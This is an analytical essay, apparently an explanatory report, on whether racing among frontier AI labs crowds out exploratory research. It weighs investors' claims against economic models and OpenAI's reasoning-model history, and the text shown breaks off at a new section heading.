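# Does the race among the largest AI labs push aside new architectures, agents and interpretability?

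## The claim, and what counts as exploratory research

On 28 April 2026, CNBC published an article about researchers leaving the largest AI companies to found their own, and about the investors backing them. Elise Stern, a managing director at the French investment firm Eurazeo, told CNBC that companies in a race narrow their focus. As Claw Times reported her remarks, she said the large labs were giving less priority to whole areas of research: new architectures, agents, interpretability and vertical models. She said this was because these areas "don't win the immediate race", not because they were unimportant. An architecture is the design of a neural network, including which computations it performs and how they connect. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by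 examining its internal computations. A vertical model is one that a company builds for a single industry.

Alexander Joël-Carbonell, a partner at the venture capital firm HV Capital, told CNBC much the same. He said labs were under pressure to keep releasing new models quickly and to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare their models. In his view, this left little room for exploratory work, especially outside large language models.

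The companies they were criticising are mainly the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the established ones. Their main products are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nearly all the leading LLMs use the transformer, an architecture that eight Google researchers published in 2017. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, or processing power. Labs ration compute more tightly than anything else, and it is one of their largest costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's spending, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, on the basis of press reports, and its spending on training models at $4.1 billion.

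The new companies, often called neolabs, are young, privately funded firms that put research on AI models before products. Many have founders from the frontier labs. Their interests vary. According to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026), Ricursive Intelligence builds AI tools for designing chips and Periodic Labs is developing autonomous laboratories. Ineffable Intelligence and Humans& work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Researchers have continued to start such companies. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* feed listed a $1.2 billion funding round for Discovery Loop, the new company of Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

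### What the speakers stood to gain

Both investors reportedly had a stake in AMI Labs, a neolab chaired by Yann LeCun, previously the chief AI scientist at Meta. HV Capital co-led the funding round that AMI announced on 10 March 2026, seven weeks before the CNBC article. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), the text of that announcement, gives the sum raised as $1.03 billion and the company's value before the investment as $3.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) also lists HV Capital among the investors. The Greek news site in.gr described Eurazeo as a backer of AMI Labs in its account of the CNBC article, *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), but Eurazeo is not among the more than two dozen investors named in the March announcement.

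AMI develops world models, which learn an abstract representation of how situations change and what actions lead to, and use it to plan. LeCun told Reuters that predicting the next word or pixel will not by itself produce broadly capable agents, according to Startups Magazine's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises largest-ever seed round* (2026). AMI faces little competition if the frontier labs stay with language models only because a race forces them to, but it and its investors have a problem if the labs stay because language models work better than the alternatives.

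The investors could still be right. They talk to researchers who leave the labs, and Stern argued that these people know what works at scale and which promising ideas their old employers have not pursued. But the sample is skewed, because a researcher whose lab has just funded a favourite project has little reason to resign and pitch it elsewhere. Investors would therefore hear much the same complaints whether a lab had turned down 1% of good proposals or 90%.

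The argument was also circulating before CNBC reported it. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) observed that many breakaway startups were working on areas their founders considered neglected, such as AI safety, human centricity and real-world understanding. That list only partly overlaps with Stern's, so the areas the big labs are said to leave out depend partly on who is raising money.

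### Four claims in one

Stern makes four claims: that research at the large labs has narrowed, that competition is the cause, that the directions she named are among those that have lost out, and that smaller organisations stand to gain. Each can be true even if the next is false, though they are easy to accept or reject together because they make a good story.

A lab narrows when a growing share of its people and compute goes to one line of work, and this can happen without any competitors. The organisation theorist James March (1991) described how in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. An organisation that gets better at an activity earns more from it, so it does more of it and gets better still. The alternatives become less attractive, partly because nobody in the organisation has any practice with them. March noted that an organisation can become so competent at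 an inferior activity that it never takes up a superior one. A company with a monopoly on language models would face the same pressure.

Competition may even push towards more variety. In the same paper, March modelled a contest in which only first place counts. Each organisation's result is a random draw from a bell curve, and an organisation facing N rivals of equal strength has a 1/(N + 1) chance of coming first. If that organisation switches to riskier research, its average result stays the same, but very good and very bad results become more likely. Against one rival, its chance of winning stays at one half. Against two rivals, which is roughly the position of each of the three frontier labs, doubling the standard deviation of its results raises its chance from 33% to about 40%. Against ten rivals, the same change raises it from 9% to about 23%.

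On these assumptions, a lab that wants to be first should take more risks as more competitors enter, which is the opposite of what Stern described. Her account could still be right for either of two reasons. Labs may care more about not falling behind at the next release than about winning outright, and widely varying results hurt a lab that is trying to avoid last place. Or exploratory work may lower a lab's average result so much that occasional big successes can't make up for it. Both explanations are plausible, but the existence of a race doesn't by itself imply either one.

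Suppose that competition has narrowed research all the same. It might have done so at the expense of video generation or robotics, and to the benefit of agents, if agents are what customers pay for. On this point the two investors were saying different things. Stern listed areas of research. Joël-Carbonell was complaining about the lack of work outside language models, and most current agents are language models with access to tools. A lab could triple its work on agents and so prove Stern wrong on that item, and his complaint would stand. Nor do the neolabs in the news match Stern's list very well. World models are a departure in architecture, and chip design and automated laboratories are close to what she meant by vertical models, but none of the companies in TechCentral.ie's account is mainly an interpretability company. (Vertical models have more to do with which markets a company serves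 than with research as such, and the other three directions carry most of the argument.)

Smaller organisations may not gain from an opening, because they may be unable to fill it. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati co-founded, had money and well-known researchers, but in the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve later ones. Large companies can also outbid small ones. Invezz described pay offers to a few top researchers that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

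Small companies sometimes have an advantage even in areas that large labs haven't neglected. Anna Goldie, a co-founder of Ricursive Intelligence, told CNBC that chipmakers would trust only a neutral company with their most valuable designs. "We have to be Switzerland," she said, and she thought that was impossible inside Google. Neutrality would remain an advantage however much research Google did on chip design.

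Press coverage of the claim relies heavily on researchers leaving labs, which is weak evidence for any of its four parts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that some of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind had founded companies, as David Silver did with Ineffable Intelligence, while others had joined its chief rivals. Those who joined rivals are still in the race. People also leave labs because they move too slowly. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper had left Google by the time The Economist published *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. One of them, Noam Shazeer, complained that big companies saw too much risk to their brands ever to launch anything fun. He was objecting to caution, which a more intense race might have reduced.

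### What makes research exploratory

Joël-Carbonell's phrase was "genuinely exploratory research", so the claim depends heavily on what counts as genuine exploration. March's paper is the standard reference for the distinction between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the pursuit of new possibilities, including search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play and discovery. Exploitation is the use of old certainties, including refinement, production, efficiency and execution. Organisations need both, and the two compete for the same resources. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method that is worse than something it never tried.

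March argues that exploration is more vulnerable than exploitation because its returns are less certain, arrive later and appear further from the people who made the decision. He also drew on earlier work that distinguished refining an existing technology from inventing a new one. People in the AI debate apply three tests that come from these ideas, usually without saying which one they mean. They judge research by how uncertain its outcome is, how far it departs from the current method, or how long its returns will take to arrive.

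Uncertainty alone does not make research exploratory. Nobody knows in advance whether a training run ten times larger than the last one will be worth its cost, but a bigger run of the same kind is about the least exploratory thing a frontier lab does.

Time to payoff is also misleading because a project's length doesn't show whether it is exploratory. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, spoke of a long-term research roadmap towards an automated researcher. Such a plan can run for years and still be built on language models throughout. A small team can test an unfamiliar network design and learn within a week that it is hopeless.

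Distance from the current method seems closest to what the two investors meant. Markus Wulfmeier set a demanding version of this standard in an interview for SPRIND, a German public agency that funds breakthrough innovation. He said a real breakthrough would show a different trajectory and force the leading labs to revise their assumptions. His examples included a tenfold gain in data or compute efficiency and a training method that does not depend on ever more data. A slightly better score on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered would not qualify. But he was describing results, and a lab has to divide up its budget before it has any. Distance also depends on the point of comparison. Ineffable Intelligence uses reinforcement learning, a familiar technique that the frontier labs also use to train their language models, but its hope of learning mainly from experience, with much less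 reliance on human data, is far from current practice.

The most workable definition combines two of the tests and counts research as exploratory if its outcome is uncertain and it departs from the method a lab already relies on. The third test, time to payoff, indicates how hard the work will be to defend when budgets are tight, but not whether it is exploratory. The table applies all three tests to some typical projects. The entries are rough judgements, and people in the field would argue about several of them.

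| Project | Uncertain outcome | Far from the current method | Slow to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger training run of the same design | Somewhat | No | No |
| Training a language model to use more tools | Somewhat | No | No |
| Automating AI research with language models | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Working out how an existing model reaches its answers | Yes | Studies the method without replacing it | Often |
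| World models in place of next-word prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interpretability is hard to classify as exploratory research. It is uncertain enough to qualify, and it requires skills quite unlike those needed to train a bigger model, but most of it studies the current kind of model. It therefore offers a good deal to people who want labs to look beyond the next release, but nothing to those who want them to look beyond language models.

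Whether most of a lab's research budget counts as exploratory depends on how broadly the word is defined. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, used only a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of OpenAI's research and development compute went to scaling experiments (smaller runs that show how a design behaves as it grows), synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. A research director can call all of this exploration, because it comes before the final run and any of it may fail. A critic who counts only work outside language models would exclude nearly all of the scaling experiments and synthetic data, along with a large part of the basic research, since much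 of that is also about language models.

A hypothetical lab uses 25% of its research compute for final runs, 60% for scaling experiments and synthetic data, and 15% for basic research, a third of which has nothing to do with language models. The lab's director can say that 75% of the compute goes to exploration, while a critic who counts only basic research unrelated to language models will say 5%. They agree on the facts but define exploration differently. The public argument over OpenAI in February 2026 was somewhat similar. Chen said that long-term, foundational research took the majority of the company's compute, while people close to the company told the Financial Times, in a story carried by The Irish Times, that researchers outside language models often had their requests for compute turned down.

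### Neglected and deprioritised

Stern said "deprioritised", while the founders in the Axios piece thought in terms of neglect, and these are different accusations. To deprioritise a direction is to give it a smaller share of staff, compute or management attention than it had before, which anyone with the lab's accounts for two different years could check. A direction is neglected if it receives too little effort for its value. Judging that requires an estimate of what the research would be worth, which no set of accounts can provide.

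Deprioritising a research direction is different from neglecting it, since a lab may drop a direction because it is a dead end. A direction whose share has risen every year may still be neglected if it started from almost nothing or has since become much more valuable. Stern was claiming that the areas were both deprioritised and neglected, since she said they had lost priority but still mattered. Her claim that they still mattered is a judgement about value, and her firm had already invested based on it.

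The value of research also depends on whose interests are counted. March remarked that what is good for an organisation is not always good for the larger social system around it. A lab that publishes an interpretability discovery pays the whole cost of making it, but every rival can use the result. Economists use the term appropriability for the share of a discovery's value that its discoverer can keep before others copy it. Where appropriability is low, a lab may spend as much on a subject as its own interest justifies and still spend far less than the public would want. Outsiders could fairly call that neglect, although the lab's shareholders would have no grounds to.

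When a lab's budget is growing fast, the lab can deprioritise exploratory research, by the definition above, and still spend more on it. For example, a lab with a research budget of $1 billion might spend 30% of it, or $300 million, on exploratory work. Some years later the budget is $5 billion and the exploratory share is 15%, or $750 million. The share has halved, but the spending is two and a half times what it was, so the lab's managers can truthfully say they spend more on exploratory research than ever. The lab would be spending less than before only if the share fell below 6% of the new budget.

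Real budgets have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its compute budget for 2025. Part of that compute serves customers, so the research budget may not have tripled. If it did, a research direction that had 30% of it in 2025 could fall to 10% in 2026 while receiving the same amount of money.

Whether the share or the sum is the better guide depends on what an experiment costs. Suppose a convincing trial of a new idea cost $10 million when the lab's research budget was $1 billion. The $300 million then paid for 30 trials. If a trial is convincing only when it comes near the scale of the lab's best model, and that scale has become five times as expensive, each trial now costs $50 million and the $750 million pays for 15. The lab is spending more but trying half as many ideas, as the share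 suggests. If a small trial is good enough, it still costs $10 million and the lab can afford 75. The share is also the better guide to management attention, since a chief scientist has the same number of hours in the week whatever the budget. The OpenAI researchers who, according to The Irish Times, received some compute but too little to validate their ideas needed the expensive kind of trial, and a larger total for research would not have helped them unless their own allowance grew with it.

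## The view that competition narrows research

Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models as a vice-president of research, left the company in January 2026. Later that month, three months before Stern's remarks to CNBC, he made a more detailed version of her argument on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to a summary of the episode, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he compared the large labs to the makers of commercial airliners, whose planes look alike because of strong economic pressures. A lab has to offer the best model at the lowest price because its customers can switch at any time, and it risks losing market share if it moves its researchers to something fundamentally different. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does best by sticking to the established method even if all of them would gain from exploring.

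A week earlier, Tworek had given the podcast Core Memory several reasons for the labs' caution. A summary of that interview, *Jerry Tworek* (2026), lists the need to ship the best model every quarter, organisation charts that fix what each team may study, and pay so high that researchers fear a bad performance review. The quarterly race is competition in the sense Stern meant. Rigid teams come with size, and a company without rivals could have them too. High pay is partly a result of competition, because labs bid against one another for staff. Tworek isn't neutral either. He wanted to work on new architectures and on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training without forgetting what it knew, and he has since founded a neolab, Core Automation.

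Customers move between labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million a few months later. It also cited an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that OpenAI's share of the market for business customers had fallen to 27%. ChatGPT still had a large lead among consumers, with more than 800 million weekly users. None of these figures shows that a lab lost customers because it explored. Tworek said OpenAI had neglected coding when it concentrated on its consumer product, which is exploitation rather than exploration, and was now working hard to regain market share. His example does suggest that a lab can lose customers when it neglects a product they use.

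The airliner comparison doesn't show that competition makes products similar, because an aircraft maker with no rivals would probably also build a tube with two wings. Stern's second claim, that competition is the cause, needs a reason why rivals would choose a narrower range of research than a single owner of all the labs would.

### The cost of thinking alike

Tworek said that 100 researchers who think the same thing are essentially one researcher. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) illustrated a version of that idea in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing with toy models, so they all sensibly use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

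In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises quickly as the first people take it up, then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceiling is 60% for X-rays and 30% for toy models, and ten people get a method about 63% of the way to its ceiling. Kitcher assumes, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods can't both succeed. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of success. If 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, the chance is 89%, because those 47 would have added almost nothing to the X-ray method's chance.

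Kitcher then replaced these high-minded chemists with egoists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance falls as more people join the same method. With the same figures, about 67 egoists end up working on X-rays and 33 on models, and the community's chance of success is again about 89%. Competition for the prize produces this division of labour without anyone planning it.

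Competition can fail to spread researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass of people before it shows any promise, because one researcher who leaves the popular method contributes too little to make the move worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A frontier lab can do that, so on this model the large labs should be fairly good at spreading researchers across methods. The model's result may be fragile, however. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page, Ryan Muldoon and a co-author have argued that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour.

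Kitcher's chemists also have no customers, so a chemist who tries the unlikely method gives up only the chance of winning with the likely one. The labs Tworek describes lose income while they try an unlikely method.

### Why rivals choose similar projects

Rivals may choose similar research projects even when they have no customers to lose. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two firms working on the same problem. Only the best result has any value to society, and the firm that produces it receives all of that value. Each firm chooses how different to make its project from its rival's. Similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and more unusual projects cost more.

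The effect is easiest to see if an unusual project has a lower chance of success instead of a higher cost. Suppose the standard project has a 20% chance and both labs run it identically, so they succeed or fail together. Society then has a 20% chance of getting the discovery, and each lab has a 10% chance of the prize. If one lab switched to an unusual project with an independent 10% chance of success, society's chance would rise to 28%. But the lab that switched would win the prize only 9% of the time, while its rival's chance would rise from 10% to 19%. Most of the benefit goes to the rival, which faces no competition for the prize whenever the unusual project fails. The lab therefore stays with the standard project, although a company that owned both labs would switch one of them to the unusual project.

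This is the best theoretical support for Tworek's picture, since it shows rivalry leading firms to similar projects even when the winner keeps the full value of the discovery. But the result depends on the extra cost of unusual projects. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that if an unusual project cost no more and had the same prospects, both firms and society would want projects to be as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, had found that neither society nor firms care about similarity for its own sake. In AI, an unusual project probably costs more, because a lab has built its software, data and staff experience around one kind of model.

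Other results point the opposite way. Letina (2016), in *the road not taken*, modelled the range of projects that firms develop and found that more intense competition increases the variety, while a merger reduces it. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves found that rivals take too much risk in a large class of cases. Suppose one firm's result will fall somewhere between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. A rival that chooses a project with results between 3 and 6 has the same average, but it can beat even a 5. A wider spread of results helps a contender for first place in March's contest for the same reason.

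The two findings in Dasgupta and Maskin's paper are compatible. If firms all take the same large gamble, their research can be both too risky and too similar. Several labs paying for ever larger training runs of similar models fit this description reasonably well.

### Quick projects and crowded fields

Labs also choose which problems to work on, and speed affects that choice. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race to discover easy but less valuable things. They also found a second distortion, in which firms work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value, so a race doesn't push all research towards easy problems.

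Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) showed in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* that the racing effect grows with the number of firms. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, and each loses half its value once the other exists. The vaccine should come first, because that order is worth 13 (10 plus 3) and the reverse is worth 11 (6 plus 5), but the drug is quicker to discover. Once either has been invented, all the firms turn to the other and are equally likely to find it.

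Suppose that a firm discovers the drug 2.2 times as fast as the vaccine, and that firms don't mind waiting for their money. A firm working alone develops the vaccine first and earns 13. If two firms are working on the vaccine, each expects to earn 6.5 by staying and about 6.3 by switching to the drug, so both stay. With three firms, each expects about 4.3 by staying and about 4.5 by switching, so a third competitor is enough to make a firm abandon the more valuable project. In March's model, a third competitor made risky research more attractive. The models differ in that March held average quality fixed, while Bryan and colleagues let firms give up value for speed.

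They also estimated the size of the distortion in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The best allocation for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on novel compounds. If firms had kept the full social value of their inventions, only a small part of the vaccine gap, which they put at 10.2%, would have remained. Racing therefore caused some of the distortion, but firms' inability to capture the full value of their inventions caused much more. *Competition and Quality in Science*, a study of structural biology, examined the quality of research rather than its direction and found that researchers carry out the more competitive projects to a poorer standard.

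In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) derive crowding without any difference in speed. They assume a fixed supply of researchers, each of whom goes where the expected reward is highest. Suppose one researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and two have a 75% chance between them. One problem is worth 150 and another is worth 100. If the researchers take one each, the expected total is 75 plus 50, or 125. If both take the more valuable problem, the total is only 112.5. But each then expects 56.25, which is more than the 50 available on the other problem, so both choose the more valuable one.

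A "hot" field in this model is one with a high expected return per researcher, and it may consist of small improvements in a very fertile area. Language models fit that description well. Patents don't solve the crowding problem, because they give a firm rights over an answer, and the crowding happens because nobody owns the unsolved question. But the model has many firms, each of which ignores its effect on the others. A lab with a thousand researchers cares if they get in one another's way, because it pays them all. Three large labs should therefore crowd a field less than the same researchers would working separately.

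Economists also disagree about whether concentration is always wasteful. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that Bryan and Lemus assume researchers can change fields at no cost and don't duplicate one another's work. On those assumptions, the best plan is for everyone to work on the most valuable problem until somebody solves it, then move to the next.

Rapid progress adds a further bias towards the technology already in use. Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considered a scientist who can improve either the current technology or an alternative that may replace it in the next period. Improving the current technology earns money at once, while improving the alternative earns nothing until the replacement happens, and by then somebody else may have produced a better version. With an even chance of replacement, success with the current technology pays 3.5 times as much as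 success with the alternative if the chance of being overtaken is 20%, and 21 times as much if it is 90%. Where every lab releases a better model each quarter, as Tworek describes, an early version of something new is likely to be out of date before anyone wants to buy it. Acemoglu's partial remedy was a supply of researchers, of whom Tworek seems to be one, whose unusual skills, beliefs or tastes lead them to pursue alternatives even when that isn't the most profitable choice.

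These models support some items on Stern's list more than others. A new architecture would be slow to develop and could be overtaken before it sold, so a race should discourage labs from working on one. Agents built from existing language models are much quicker to produce, and customers already pay for them, so competition should draw labs towards agents. The prediction for interpretability is less clear, and depends on whether a lab can use what it learns to improve its own products or only adds to what everyone knows.

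### What an established lab has to lose

Arguments that established firms are reluctant to innovate often go back to Arrow (1962). *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* compares the reward that a monopolist and an outside inventor would get from the same invention. Suppose a lab makes a profit of 100 from its language models, and a new kind of model would replace them and make 130. A newcomer would gain 130, but the established lab would gain only 30 because it would give up the 100 it already makes.

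This helps to explain why a newcomer might pursue an idea that a successful company leaves alone, but it supports Stern less than it seems to. The incumbent's disadvantage can never exceed its existing profit, so it matters less for bigger discoveries. If the new kind of model would make a profit of 1,000, the newcomer gains 1,000, while the established lab gains 900 because it loses its existing profit of 100. Existing profits should therefore deter an incumbent least from pursuing the breakthroughs that neolabs promise their investors.

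Arrow was also describing a monopoly protected from new entrants. He considered a company with a temporary lead, in a market that others could enter with their own inventions, closer to competition than to monopoly. A frontier lab is in that position. If it expects a rival to introduce the new kind of model anyway, it can't count on keeping its profit of 100, so it has more reason to introduce the model first. Arrow's argument therefore implies that competition should encourage a lab to replace its own product.

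### A game with two labs

Tworek's argument assumes incentives like those in the following game, whose numbers are invented. Two labs share a market worth 100. Each can either improve its current model or explore something different. If both improve, they earn 50 each. If only one explores, its product falls behind and it earns 20, while its rival earns 80. If both explore, neither falls behind, and each again earns 50 from its current product.

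A lab that explores also has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 300. Suppose first that the other lab copies it immediately, so each gets 150. A lab that explores alone can expect 20 plus 10% of 150, or 35. Its rival can expect 80 plus the same 15, or 95. If both explore, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, and each can expect 78.5.

Improving is the better choice whatever the other lab does. It yields 50 instead of 35 if the rival improves, and 95 instead of 78.5 if the rival explores. Both labs therefore improve and earn 50 each, although they would earn 78.5 each if both explored. Competition prevents the research in this game, because a single company that owned both labs would have them both explore and raise its expected income from 100 to 157.

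The result reverses if the discoverer keeps the whole 300, with each lab getting half on average if both explore, and the chance of a breakthrough is 20%. Against a rival that improves, exploring then yields 80 and improving yields 50. Against a rival that explores, exploring yields 104 and improving yields 80. The table also shows the results of making only one of these two changes.

| Chance of a breakthrough | Who gets the 300 | If the rival improves: improve / explore | If the rival explores: improve / explore |
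|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both labs equally | 50 / 35 | 95 / 78.5 |
| 10% | The discoverer | 50 / 50 | 80 / 78.5 |
| 20% | Both labs equally | 50 / 50 | 110 / 104 |
| 20% | The discoverer | 50 / 80 | 80 / 104 |

Neither change is enough by itself. A lab that explores against an improving rival gives up 30 in current income. Its expected return is 300 times the chance of a breakthrough times the share it can keep, so exploring pays only if the chance times the share is more than 10%. The chance must be above 10% if the lab keeps everything and above 20% if it keeps half. If a third lab could also copy the breakthrough, the explorer would keep only a third and, if it still gave up 30, would need a chance above 30%. This is one way more competitors could reduce exploration.

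The game assumes that customers as a group spend just as much when neither lab improves its product, which makes exploration look more attractive. But the dilemma would remain even if each lab's current income fell from 50 to 40 when both explored, because joint exploration would still be worth 68.5 to each. A more serious simplification is that each lab in the game must choose between improving and exploring, while a real lab can move a tenth of its researchers to something new. If those researchers were contributing little to the current model, the lab would give up far less than a tenth of the 30, and this modest exploration could be worthwhile even at poor odds. Tworek's argument is most convincing for work that needs a large part of a lab's staff or compute before anyone can tell whether it succeeds. He suspects that continual learning is such a case, since it needs research at a scale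 that only a handful of labs can afford. He also compared the cost of a machine learning experiment to that of a Hollywood film.

### How fast ideas are copied

A lab's share of the gains from a breakthrough depends largely on how long it has the idea to itself. Suppose the 300 comes in evenly over two years and the labs share it equally once the rival has caught up. With a four-month lead, the discoverer keeps about 58%, and exploring against an improving rival is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 17%. With a one-year lead, the discoverer keeps 75%, and the chance of success only needs to be above about 13%.

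There is no good measurement of how long copying takes in AI. Release dates give a rough indication. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. But a rival may have started work on its own version before it saw the finished product, and winning customers may take longer than matching a model's test scores.

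Ideas spread beyond the organisations that develop them in several ways. Knowing that something is possible can greatly help others do it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that about 25 organisations could have made one at the end of 1947 if they had known it was possible. Arrow pointed out that employees take information with them when they change companies, as researchers at the frontier labs often do. He thought basic research was especially unlikely to be rewarded because other people use its results in their own inventions.

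A lab can also copy some of a rival's abilities, without learning how the rival achieved them, by training a model on the outputs of the rival's model. This is called distillation. A speaker in a podcast published with WEKA's *Why the AI Memory Wall Depends on Storage, Not DRAM* said Elon Musk had admitted under oath, in his court case against OpenAI, that even frontier labs distil from one another. This account is second-hand and doesn't indicate how much the labs gain from it. Distillation can pass on a model's skills, but it doesn't reveal a design that makes the model cheaper to train or run, so a rival would get only part of what it wanted from a new architecture.

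Google invented the transformer, but its rivals build on it too, which shows that a lab may keep little of the advantage from a discovery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reported Tworek's view that the industry committed to the transformer about six years before he spoke, or around 2020. But Google published the design, so its experience is weak evidence of how long a lab could protect a discovery it kept secret.

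Tworek himself thinks an early lead can last. He said OpenAI's head start in training transformers, and later in large-scale reinforcement learning, gave it compounding advantages, and he compared this to leads in chip manufacturing that some countries never closed. He thinks Google caught up both because it made good decisions and because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly. If he is right, a lab that makes a breakthrough can keep much of its value, so labs have more reason to explore than his airliner comparison implies.

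He could still be right about both if the chance of a breakthrough is low enough. In the game, even a lab that keeps the entire 300 has no reason to explore alone when its chance of success is 5%. Nobody knows what that chance is for a new architecture or for continual learning, and a lab can't work it out from its experience with language models. Tworek said the conflict between exploring and exploiting has no real solution because labs don't know what they would find in the places they haven't tried.

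## The view that large labs explore enough, or are right to concentrate

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagrees with Tworek about what competition rewards, and his argument implies that a lab has to explore to win. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he agreed that AI research had never been so competitive. He said a lab can always ship a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but finding the next paradigm, a new general way of making models better, matters far more. He added that the lab that finds it shapes how the method develops and learns the surrounding ideas first.

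Other defenders of the large labs agree that research has narrowed and think the narrowing is justified. They argue that one method has earned most of the resources, and that properly testing an alternative takes a large lab's compute. An example of a lab backing an unpopular idea under pressure supports Chen's case but does little to support theirs.

### OpenAI's bet on reasoning models

Chen's example is the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning to get better at choosing steps that lead to correct answers. Before reasoning models, labs relied on training models to predict text (pre-training) and then to follow instructions (post-training).

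OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning before it had language models. In a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, recalled a long struggle to find an environment in which a model could learn about the real world. Language models provided one, and the company then looked for a way to combine them with reinforcement learning. One of the o1 researchers told an OpenAI audience that they had joined in 2021 to work on reasoning. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that by 2022, while colleagues launched ChatGPT, a team called MathGen was teaching models to solve high school math competition problems. In his December 2025 interview, Chen said the company had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier.

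The bet was unpopular because the existing method was doing so well. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said colleagues asked why they should do something else when they had a machine that worked. He gave credit to Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist, and said getting the whole company behind the idea still took a lot of steering.

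Even researchers who wanted something new disagreed about what it should be. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that many colleagues saw reinforcement learning as a way to get more out of limited data and were less interested in letting a model use more compute while it answered. Brown expected reasoning to take a long time to work out, but Sutskever told him it might not be that hard.

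Much of OpenAI's early work on reasoning models failed. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said the company's leaders kept investing through the setbacks. Lightman was less sure until a model trained with the new method beat the specialised maths systems the team had built. He also saw it identify its own mistakes and backtrack, which he had not expected from a model that predicts one word after another. Chen and Pachocki told a16z that software bugs could go unnoticed and invalidate months of experiments, and that they had run into several such bugs while developing the first reasoning models. A less patient lab might have dropped a good idea because of a bug.

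OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 in September 2024. The table compares o1's scores with those of GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths exam for strong US high school students | 12% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 51% | 77% |

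OpenAI's o1 did better on the science questions than the PhD holders the company had recruited for comparison. But human judges did not prefer the preview version for some writing tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* described o1's scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, as modest. Its successor, o3, was more useful in practice. Brown used it for web research that took about three minutes, and one of the two OpenAI leaders told a16z that o3 was the first reasoning model he could use every day, because he could mostly trust it with a mathematical derivation. The reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*.

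Besides DeepSeek, Latent Space named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the labs that soon had reasoning models of their own. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Brown also described a colleague who moved to a competing lab between OpenAI's discovery and its announcement of o1, and who thought OpenAI was making too much of the idea. He said the new employer saw the idea's importance only when o1 came out, and then redirected its whole research agenda.

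### What one successful bet can show

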